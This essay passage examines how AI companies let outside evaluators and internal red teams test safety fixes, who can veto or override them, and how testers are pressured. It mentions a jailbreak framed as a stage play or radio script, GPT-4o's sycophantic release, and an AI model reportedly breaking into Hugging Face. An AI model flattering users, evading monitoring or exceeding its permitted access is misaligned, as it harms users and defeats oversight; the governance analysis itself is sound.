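In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began using arrangements of this kind. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff can share information with them much as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

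METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see this team's work.

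CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a three-tier system, with METR's access at the top level. Bottom-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a company risk report. Middle-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public. Top-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access.

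The difference between the tiers would matter if an evaluator found that a fix had failed. An evaluator in the middle or top tier could publish that conclusion even if Anthropic disliked it. In the bottom tier, Anthropic could stop publication, and outsiders might not learn that anyone had tested the fix. Anthropic does sometimes give approval, since SecureBio published a pilot review of an earlier risk report.

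METR's finances are unusually separate from the companies it examines. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them, so it still depends on companies for something it can't easily buy elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, is among the critics who doubt that METR is independent, since it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. Personal ties don't fit neatly into the three kinds of independence, but they could influence what a tester is willing to publish.

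Accenture, a large consulting company, has a different problem because Anthropic pays it directly, although Anthropic wants pooled or government funding in the long term. Anthropic chose Accenture in September to attack models, assess whether they behave as intended and test safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's but that the details were "still being worked out".

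On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with leading AI companies. Accenture has such business with Anthropic. In December 2025, it announced a joint business group with Anthropic, training for about 30,000 staff, and new products to sell with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. If Accenture reported that an important safeguard had failed, the report could damage a product its own consultants sell.

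The best argument for using Accenture is that it has seen many businesses and governments use AI, so it may think of failures that a safety non-profit would miss. That may well be right about its skill at finding failures, but it doesn't remove the commercial conflict. One answer would be to let Accenture look for failures but have someone else decide whether the fixes work.

### OpenAI's four assessors

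OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They don't all cover the same kind of work, as the summary below shows.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
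| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, with some public reporting |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a separate test of its monitoring planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks; no pay; nothing published about internal-only models |

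The agreements with Apollo and Transluce differ most in what each may publish. According to Apollo's own summary, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz also quotes an "attestation" rule, under which Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

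If an engineer mentioned over lunch that somebody had switched off a safeguard during a test, Apollo could look for proof in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the remark. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish the remark. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of information that an outsider can't get by attacking the model.

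UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo Research's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, that OpenAI will decide whether to grant it, and that the final report will list any requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. So if Transluce found a weak test on an unreleased model, the committee would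 learn about it but the public might not.

Critics objected that these terms fell short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, also objects that the company has too much control over what the assessors investigate.

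To retest one filter, an evaluator mainly needs the right version, its design documents and enough time. The engineers' Slack messages would help more with finding out whether they privately think the filter is weak or have already seen it fail.

Goodfire's role looks the least like an outside judge's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes Goodfire as analysing models during training to help with debugging and alignment, and Mowshowitz compares this to contract work for OpenAI. The work could be very useful, but if Goodfire helps to design a fix, somebody else should retest it.

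### The right to examine and the right to reject

Transluce's published terms cover access, pay, staffing, disputes and publication, but give it no say over whether OpenAI accepts a fix. It can take a dispute to executives and then to the board committee, but that procedure concerns access, redactions and other working conditions. The published roles of the other three assessors, and of METR at Anthropic, are also to examine and report. The company could therefore keep a fix even after an evaluator had published a conclusion that it failed.

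Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank examiner's regulator can order the bank to make changes. METR can embarrass Anthropic, which may often be enough, but embarrassment works best when outsiders can understand the problem and the company cares what they think.

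None of these agreements is mainly about retesting fixes. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time for the company to fix findings before publication. That is sensible, because publishing a working attack too early would help attackers. But a report could then announce a problem and its fix together when there was outside evidence only for the problem. In October, CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits, had not verified OpenAI's fixes for flaws they found in its monitoring system. Evaluators could avoid confusion by stating next to each fix whether they had retested it themselves.

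### People who report a jailbreak uninvited

Sometimes the finder has no agreement with the company. Imagine that a novelist asks the chatbot for help with a scene, receives what looks like a working bomb recipe and reports it. A month later, she sends the same prompt once and gets a refusal. If the prompt originally produced the recipe on 30% of tries, she would most likely get a refusal even if nobody had changed anything.

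Ten refusals in a row would be much better evidence, because an unchanged chatbot would produce them only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). But ten requests for a bomb recipe could get her account closed. Even if she took the risk, she would have retested only her own prompt.

In a 2023 version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, OpenAI promised people who reported security flaws a timely first response, timely work on a fix and legal protection for research that followed the rules. It would also credit the first person to report a unique flaw if the report led to a change in code or configuration. In return, finders had to keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. OpenAI did not commit to telling finders whether anyone had retested the fix, and receiving credit would not show them that the fix worked.

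The novelist has no stake in the filter passing, and she has already thought of one approach that the company missed. But she may know nothing about chemistry and has no access to the design, so it would make little sense to let her decide whether the fix is good enough. The company could still invite her to try a few variants before it closes the finding, and tell her who retested the fix and whether it passed. It could do both without giving her the filter's design documents.

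### Matching the judge to the finding

Bringing in outside testers for every finding would be wasteful. IEEE 1012 scales the amount of checking to the severity and likelihood of a failure, and NASA reserves its independent programme for selected missions. A company could similarly base its choice of tester on what would happen if it accepted a fix that turned out to be narrow.

- If the harm would be minor and easy to undo, an engineer who didn't write the fix can retest it. A chatbot that swears too much when it plays a pirate belongs here.
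- If people could get seriously hurt, the internal red team should retest the fix with attacks of its own choosing, and should report to someone who doesn't own the release date.
- If many people could die, or the damage would be irreversible, outside testers should also retest it. They need the design documents, their own methods, funding that doesn't depend on the verdict, and the right to publish whether the fix passed.

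In every case, the engineers should still test first. An urgent patch can go live before the retest, as long as the finding stays open.

This rule depends on a severity rating, and a team in a hurry will be tempted to call everything minor. The red team should therefore set the rating, and the engineers should be able to challenge it but not lower it themselves. A finding should also move up a severity level if someone gets past two successive fixes, because that is good evidence that the company's usual testers are missing something.

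For the stage-play filter, the rating depends heavily on what the chemist finds. If the procedure in the play would work and could kill many people, the company should pay for outside testers. If it would produce nothing worse than a bad smell, the internal red team can do the retest, but it should still check whether the chatbot gives better instructions when someone asks for a radio script.

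## Sign-off rights: advice, veto and override

Suppose the internal red team retests the stage-play filter by asking for a radio script. The chatbot gives bomb instructions in 7 of 10 tries, and the chemist says they would work. The filter has therefore not met the pass condition. The engineers reply that hardly anyone asks for radio scripts, and that a new version of the chatbot that includes the filter is due out on Thursday. What happens next depends on what the company allows the red team to do when a fix fails.

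A sign-off right is a formal role in accepting a fix. It comes in roughly four strengths:

- Advice: the red team gives its opinion, and the person who decides can ignore it.
- Required agreement: the company can't accept the fix until the red team signs. If the testers refuse, they and the engineers have to negotiate, and the rules name nobody to break a deadlock.
- Overridable veto: the red team can reject the fix, and the rejection stands unless a named superior overrides it.
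- Final veto: the rejection stands until a new version of the fix passes, whatever anyone senior thinks.

| | Pass | Fail | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The company may accept the fix | The company may still accept the fix | The company may accept the fix |
| Required agreement | The company may accept the fix | The finding stays open while the two sides negotiate | The finding stays open |
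| Overridable veto | The company may accept the fix | The finding stays open unless the named superior overrides | Depends on the default the company has chosen |
| Final veto | The company may accept the fix | The finding stays open until a new version passes | Depends on the default the company has chosen |

A rejected fix can stay on, since a filter that stops attacks written as stage plays but not as radio scripts is better than no filter. The rejection keeps the finding open and holds up any release that depends on the fix.

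I expect a veto that someone can override to work better in a real dispute than a rule requiring both sides to agree, even though required agreement may sound stronger. An override at least shows who made the decision. Without a tie-breaker, the dispute tends to end when a senior manager speaks privately to one side, and nobody writes down why the testers changed their minds.

### When testing ends without a verdict

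A retest can end without a verdict because the chemist goes on holiday, or because the engineers change the filter halfway through and the earlier results no longer apply. A team that hasn't finished testing may have no grounds for a veto. The company then falls back on a default, which it may never have chosen deliberately.

A hypothetical company makes 100 fixes a year, 40 of them narrow patches. Its red team has time to finish half of the retests, and it recognises every narrow patch it retests. The team holds a final veto, but the company treats silence as consent, so the team stops 20 narrow patches and the other 20 go through untested.

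The same team could instead have a weaker veto that executives can override. In this case, executives override half of its vetoes, but any fix without a verdict stays open. The testers reject 20 narrow patches, executives accept 10 of them, and the 20 patches without a verdict stay open. Ten narrow patches are accepted, half as many as under the final veto.

One drawback of the stricter default is that 30 of the company's 60 good fixes will also be waiting for a tester. The default also lets a red team block a fix by never testing it. A fair rule would keep the finding open but let the engineers ask for a completion date, and would send the matter to a named superior if the testers missed that date.

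Developers face a similar problem when they can't tell how capable a model is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. In February, Anthropic (2026) instead determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that this possibility was getting harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the model's sabotage risks, as it had promised to do for models of that strength. Neither case involved a fix, but a company with an unfinished retest could likewise apply the stricter rule, or make a judgement call and do extra work to support it.

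### Who decides at OpenAI

The *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI published in April 2025 gives its Safety Advisory Group three options, which closely match the columns of the table. The group can say it is confident in the safeguards and recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend changes. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision on every recommendation and accepts any residual risk.

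On the four-level scale, the group's role is advice. The framework is unusually explicit that leadership can decide without the group taking part, and adds that the group has no ability to "filibuster". This keeps the group from stalling a decision, but it also means that leadership doesn't have to wait when the group asks for more testing. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes the final decision within the group.

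The board has more power, since it can reverse a decision or order a different course of action. In *An update on our safety & security practices*, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, and said at the time that the committee and the full board could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Directors can therefore stop a launch that the chief executive wants, but to act on a red team's objection they would first have to learn of it. OpenAI says it documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and that employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendation, with some exceptions for sensitive information.

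The framework treats red-teaming as a source of evidence but gives testers no vote. They might measure, for example, how much effort it takes to get past a safeguard, or how many fake accounts they can create without detection. The framework also suggests measuring how long the company takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak. Used alone, that measure would reward narrow patches, because they are the quickest to make. The Safety Advisory Group also aims to recommend actions that are as "targeted and non-disruptive" as possible while still reducing the risk. That aim is sensible, but an engineer could easily cite it to defend a filter that only blocks stage plays.

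The stage-play filter probably wouldn't reach the group. The framework covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but not ordinary explosives. For most of the findings a red team produces in a normal week, the framework doesn't specify who accepts the fix.

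In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It uses a lower bar for harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It says OpenAI won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough further safeguards. The document leaves open who would exercise this apparent veto by deciding what is acceptable, and refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for that. It says the company "may" consult outside experts. OpenAI (2026) said when it announced the new document that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach.

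When OpenAI announced its rewrite of the framework on 18 August, it said the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted its newest systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to its Astra model and linked to the April 2025 version. On 18 November, OpenAI still described a Safety Advisory Group and an overseeing board committee, and said that safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The 2025 division of power therefore seems to have survived so far. It is less clear who does the work under that structure, because the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

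### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic used to name its final decision-makers plainly. Under the October 2024 rules in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff sent a report on a model's capabilities to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Those two decided whether the model was safely below a danger threshold and settled any questions about deployment. Staff and outside experts gave feedback, partly to improve later assessments.

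Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and has revised it several times since, with version 3.4 taking effect on 8 July. Much of the policy now relies on Risk Reports, in which the company explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, and on outside reviews of those reports. In April, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in choosing the company's board, request such reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. This gives the trust influence over who examines Anthropic's reasoning, but not the power to refuse a fix.

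In its current policy, Anthropic says it wants its internal red team to become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. This target concerns the team's skill and doesn't appear to come with any authority to reject a safeguard, so a company could meet it and still be free to ignore its red team.

For the industry as a whole, though, Anthropic says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate, which would give outsiders the power to reject them. Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations by itself, because if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

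Google DeepMind's rules are harder to place on the scale. Google DeepMind (2025) says its risk assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". An earlier version of its framework, from February 2025, allowed general release of a model that had reached a critical capability level only after a corporate governance body found the safety case adequate. This is required agreement, but from a management body rather than the people who attacked the model.

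So the published rules give red teams at these companies a chance to influence the decision, but I can find no sign that they let a red team make the decision itself. Companies may have stronger unpublished rules. For instance, a product team could have a standing agreement never to close a finding without a tester's signature. Outsiders can't rely on an agreement like that, and neither can a tester whose manager has decided to drop it.

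### The GPT-4o release

OpenAI has described one case in which testers had doubts but no power to act on them. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how it came to release the update. The automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had given good results, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision.

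I'm not sure the testers would have used a veto if they'd had one. They hadn't identified the problem as sycophancy, and they had no reproducible failure of the kind that makes a rejection valid. On the table above, their verdict was closer to "no verdict" than to "fail". A default that extends testing when testers have serious but unexplained doubts would have helped. With a few more days to ask the model about bad business ideas and family quarrels, they might well have found out what was wrong.

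OpenAI changed its rules afterwards, saying that its safety reviews would treat problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches on the basis of qualitative signals, even when user trials looked good. This is an improvement because it removes the assumption that quantitative results always outweigh testers' impressions. But OpenAI didn't say that testers could block a launch themselves, so if they felt the same unease today, someone else would still have to decide whether it was serious enough.

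OpenAI also responded to the failure in two stages. It first changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and then restored the previous version of the model over about a day. The quick patch was reasonable because nobody treated it as the final fix.

### What the law adds

Most of the legal duties in this area require a company to assess its models, publish information or let somebody inspect it. A duty to be audited, like the agreements with embedded evaluators, doesn't give the auditor the right to reject a fix. The company could publish a damning report on the stage-play filter and still release the chatbot the same day.

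The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes fairly close to a power of refusal. Developers who sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. In many cases they also agree to use independent outside evaluators, but the developer still decides whether the risks are acceptable. At OpenAI, the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes, which gives a second group of directors a role in oversight but does not add any testers.

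METR (2025) quotes the code's first commitment, which is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, meaning one that goes beyond best practice. If it became normal for testers to hold a veto, a signatory might have to explain why its own testers lack one.

The EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, gives the European Commission a power to refuse. The Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Because this is a regulator's power over whole models, it would be poorly suited to settling a dispute about one filter. It probably affects ordinary fixes mainly indirectly, since a company's lawyers may take the red team's written objection more seriously if the Commission might read it later.

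California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a company wrote a red-team veto into its published framework, ignoring the veto could break the law, which gives companies a reason to leave it out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses 12 of these documents against 65 criteria, including some on governance, notes that new laws increasingly treat them as a way to hold companies to account. A framework that promises a red team only an advisory role can do little to hold the company to account on the team's behalf.

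Two California bills from 2025 proposed other roles for outside reviewers. As introduced, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and a certificate would have helped the developer defend itself in some lawsuits. A certifier who thought a fix was too narrow could have withheld the certificate, but the developer could still have released the model. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. That might have improved audits, but it would not have given auditors a say over releases.

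The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is weaker than any of these laws because it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked its embedded assessments to the accord, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The assessors may not hear about an internal dispute. According to Boise State Public Radio, employees who aren't on OpenAI's approved list must involve the company before they can have a substantive conversation with Apollo's assessors.

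Courts can also act after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", as ITPro reported. The court hasn't tested those claims. But in a case like this, a signed decision to ignore a red team could be used as evidence against the company.

### The case for a red-team veto

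The main argument for a veto is that the damage a delay does to the business is much easier to see than the harm it prevents. An executive who postpones a release knows which customers will complain and roughly how much money the company will lose. If the delay stops somebody from building a bomb, nobody will find out. The expense of a safeguard is also easier to see than its benefit. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, which aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, adds about 20% to the computing cost. The company hadn't been running the monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

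Competition makes this worse, and the companies' own rules take it into account. OpenAI says it could adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are serious, but the people judging whether OpenAI has met them would be under pressure from the same rival. A red team with a veto would be harder to rush.

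A veto can also work without anyone using it. If the engineers know that the red team will try radio scripts and can reject the filter, they have a reason to build something broader from the start. If the red team can only advise, it is easier to build the narrow filter and argue about it later. The number of vetoes in a year is therefore a poor measure of whether the right is useful.

### The case against

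Delay hardly affects the testers, so a tester who is slightly unsure will find it easier to reject a fix than to approve it. She may be blamed for years for an approval that goes wrong, but nobody will blame her if a delay keeps novelists from finishing a chapter. The same incentive leads testers to favour filters that block too much, unless they apply the limit on blocked harmless requests as strictly as the rest of the pass condition.

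A veto can also leave people less safe. Suppose the current public version of the chatbot gives bomb instructions in response to 240 of the 300 hidden prompts, and the new version blocks all 300 but fails on radio scripts. Vetoing the new version would keep the worse one running. Even though the red team would be right that the fix had failed, it would be wrong to hold up the release unless the company was also willing to take the old chatbot offline.

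Giving the red team the final say also creates a subtler problem with accountability. Engineers may test less carefully because they now see catching mistakes as the red team's job. If a bad fix passes, everyone else, including the executive who set the release date, can point to the red team's approval, while the red team can say it only had 80 hours.

Finally, the right to veto a fix exposes testers to pressure from management. Advisers can be blunt because their advice can't stop a launch, but senior executives may challenge the methods of a tester whose rejection would delay a launch worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Management can also fill the team with people who rarely reject anything. I think this is the strongest objection to a final veto, since it suggests that the veto might make the testers' verdicts less honest. How bad the problem gets depends largely on who employs and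 manages the testers.

Most of these objections are about stopping a release. They are much weaker against letting the red team decide whether the fix passed its retest, because that is a question of evidence. Senior staff don't need to be able to change a "fail" to a "pass". An executive who thinks the release should go ahead anyway can still approve it, but she has to acknowledge that the fix failed and that she accepts the risk.

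That is a reason to make the veto overridable in most cases. For findings that could lead to mass deaths, I would give the override to a board committee, because even a conscientious executive will find it hard to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a launch she has promised investors. A final veto makes sense for a few failures that no release could justify, such as a confirmed method for getting the model to produce a working recipe for a biological weapon. The company would still need a way to rerun a disputed test, in case the red team has made a mistake.

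### Effective challenge

Banks have had a similar argument about the models they use to price loans and estimate losses. In 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. These reviewers didn't need a final veto, but the bank couldn't simply ignore their findings.

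Under the 2011 guidance, effective challenge depended on three things:

- Incentives: the challengers should be separate enough from the developers, and paid in a way that doesn't punish them for finding problems.
- Competence: they need the technical skill to understand the model.
- Influence: they need explicit authority, standing within the bank and support from senior managers, so that a criticism leads to a change.

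OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does reasonably well on parts of this test. Its members are company leaders who have access to the relevant reports and send their recommendations directly to top leadership. Its incentives look weaker, because the people it advises choose its members and can replace them after a year. The testers who raised doubts about GPT-4o seem to have been competent but to have lacked influence.

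The guidance also allowed a bank, in urgent cases, to use a model before it had finished checking it. The exception was supposed to be temporary, with a timetable for completing the checks and limits on the model's use in the meantime. An AI company could adopt almost the same wording for a fix that has failed its retest or hasn't finished it.

The comparison with banks has limits. Adopting the phrase "effective challenge" doesn't give an AI company a regulator like a bank's. Banks can also check many of their models against later outcomes, such as how many borrowers failed to repay, but an AI company may never learn who exploited a hole in its filter.

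### How to settle a dispute

A company needs to write down its procedure before the first argument, because by Thursday morning nobody will agree on a fair one. For the radio-script case, it could work like this:

1. The red team rejects the fix in writing, identifies the part of the pass condition that the filter failed and attaches the evidence that someone else would need to reproduce the failure.
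2. The engineers reply within two working days. They can accept the result, show that they couldn't reproduce it, or argue that the attack falls outside the agreed class. "Hardly anyone does this" isn't a reply to the verdict, although it may be relevant to the risk.
3. If the two sides still disagree, the dispute goes to a named person who doesn't own the release date. She has three working days, and if she does nothing, the finding stays open.
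4. She upholds the rejection, orders another test or signs an override. The verdict remains a "fail" in all three cases unless the new test overturns it.

The deadline in the third step matters because either side could otherwise win by stalling. The engineers could prolong the argument until the release was too close to stop, or the red team could keep asking for more evidence. Some disputes can't wait three days. OpenAI has a fast track for severe risks that develop quickly, and any company that runs a public chatbot should have someone on call who can restrict it before hearing the arguments.

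An override should contain enough detail for a stranger to tell later whether it was a good decision. An invented one might read:

> The head of risk accepts that the filter failed its retest on 12 May, when requests for a radio script produced usable bomb instructions in 7 of 10 tries. She allows Thursday's release because the current public chatbot fails on 240 of the 300 hidden prompts, and the new version blocks all of them. Until a new fix passes, the chatbot will refuse to write any script that mentions explosives, and two staff members will review flagged conversations every day. The override ends on 12 June, or earlier if anyone confirms another way to get the instructions. If it ends before a new fix has passed, the company will switch off scriptwriting.

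People can check the reason given here. If the old chatbot turns out to have failed on only four prompts, the override was a mistake, and everyone will know who made it. They couldn't check a reason like "business need" in this way. OpenAI already does something similar for whole models. Its written justification for accepting a risk has to include the foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold.

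The conditions should address the failure that the testers found. Refusing scripts about explosives is crude and will frustrate some playwrights, but it blocks the radio-script route while the engineers work on something better. This temporary measure is also a fix, so the red team should spend an hour checking that it works.

Without an expiry date, a temporary exception can easily become permanent, because after a month everyone has moved on to other work. The override also needs to say what happens on that date. If nothing happens on 12 June, the override continues, which is the problem of the missing verdict again. The invented override avoids this by stating what the company will switch off. Anyone who wants an extension should have to get a new signature from someone more senior and explain why the first month wasn't long enough.

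The company should also send the board a list of its overrides. One or two a year may mean that the system can handle hard cases. If executives override 15 of the red team's 20 rejections, the team's role is advisory, whatever the policy calls it. The testers may also be rejecting too many fixes, which the board could check by counting how many of the 15 later failed in public.

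## Reporting lines and protection for people who reject a fix

A board can't learn from a list of overrides whether the red team held back any rejections. Suppose the company behind the stage-play chatbot gives its red team a veto that executives can override, and after a year the list is empty. The engineers may have become very good at building filters, or the testers may have stopped rejecting filters because they saw people punished for it.

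### How a right to reject goes unused

A tester can be pressured into passing a bad filter without being ordered to. If she reports to the head of the chatbot product, who has promised a launch on Thursday, his asking whether the radio-script finding is really "severe" can be enough, because he writes her performance review. If the product team pays for retests, it can shorten the next one, and if bonuses depend on shipping, a rejection costs her colleagues money too. If the last person to reject a filter now works on the billing page, she may pass a bad one without any prompting.

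These pressures can leave traces in a company's records, but each trace could also have an innocent explanation.

| Source of pressure | Sign to look for | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| The tester's manager owns the launch | Findings drop from "severe" to "minor" without new evidence, or a verdict softens between the draft and the final report | The first rating was a mistake, and someone recorded why |
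| The product team pays for testing | Testing hours shrink, or a contractor loses work, soon after a rejection | The company cut every team's budget |
| Bonuses follow shipping | The team rejects a smaller share of fixes just before launches or bonus dates | The late fixes really were better |
| The company moved past objectors | People who signed rejections get worse reviews, or change jobs more often, than people who signed approvals | They asked to move |

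A red team might reject 16 of 40 fixes in ordinary weeks but only 6 of 40 in the two weeks before a launch. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time. To find out whether the late fixes were better, an investigator could give an outside tester 20 accepted fixes from each period, with the dates removed. If 2 of the ordinary fixes fail and 9 of the late ones do, the red team was letting weak fixes through before launches, whether from fear or from haste. Many red teams won't have enough cases for this comparison, so the investigator may learn more from a single downgrade entered at night with no test attached.

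A team can also lack resources without anyone formally cutting its budget. When Jan Leike resigned in 2024 as co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control very capable AI, he said the team had been "struggling for compute". The company had promised it 20% of its computing power, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Superalignment was a research group, but a red team that runs automated attacks also needs computing power. An investigator can compare the amount promised with the amount delivered.

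Some objections never enter the formal record, so an investigator who read only signed verdicts would miss them. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes New York Times reporting on two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring of new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

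In its lawsuit over the break-in, California blames an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Culture is hard to prove or disprove in general terms, but emails, severity ratings and testing budgets would give the court something more specific to examine.

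### Three places to put a red team

| Placement | Access | Speed | Candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the product group | Testers see the design while it can still change | Minutes or hours | Engineers talk freely to testers, but the testers' boss wants to launch |
| Under a head of safety | Good, if the product group has to cooperate | Usually days | Testers can be franker, unless their boss also owns the fix |
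| Reporting to the board or an audit function | Depends on written rights, because engineers may volunteer little | Slow if directors have to act | Testers can be bluntest, but engineers may be most guarded |

Testers can report bad news more easily when the red team is further from the product, but it is harder for them to learn about problems from engineers. An engineer might tell a colleague at the next desk that the filter checks only the latest message, but not tell someone who reports to the board unless formally asked.

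Putting the red team under a head of safety can create a conflict of interest, because many safety departments build filters as well as attack them. If one executive is responsible for both, a fix that her red team rejects counts as a failure by her own engineers. She could give the two groups different managers and different targets, but she would still decide who gets promoted in each.

Access to the board doesn't guarantee that concerns will get priority either. In NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, five people familiar with the matter say staff took concerns about the company's own security to top leaders and the board. Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and will keep strengthening its defences.

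The most promising arrangement is probably a split reporting line, like that of a bank's internal auditors. The red team would work with the safety staff every day, but a board committee would approve the appointment, pay and removal of the team's leader. That protects the leader better than it protects the junior tester who found the radio-script attack, so the committee should also review any attempt to punish the tester.

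### What NASA built after Columbia

Spaceflight provides a test case for moving an organisation's objectors out of the launch team's control. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. At launch, a piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged the left wing. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but mission managers didn't obtain them.

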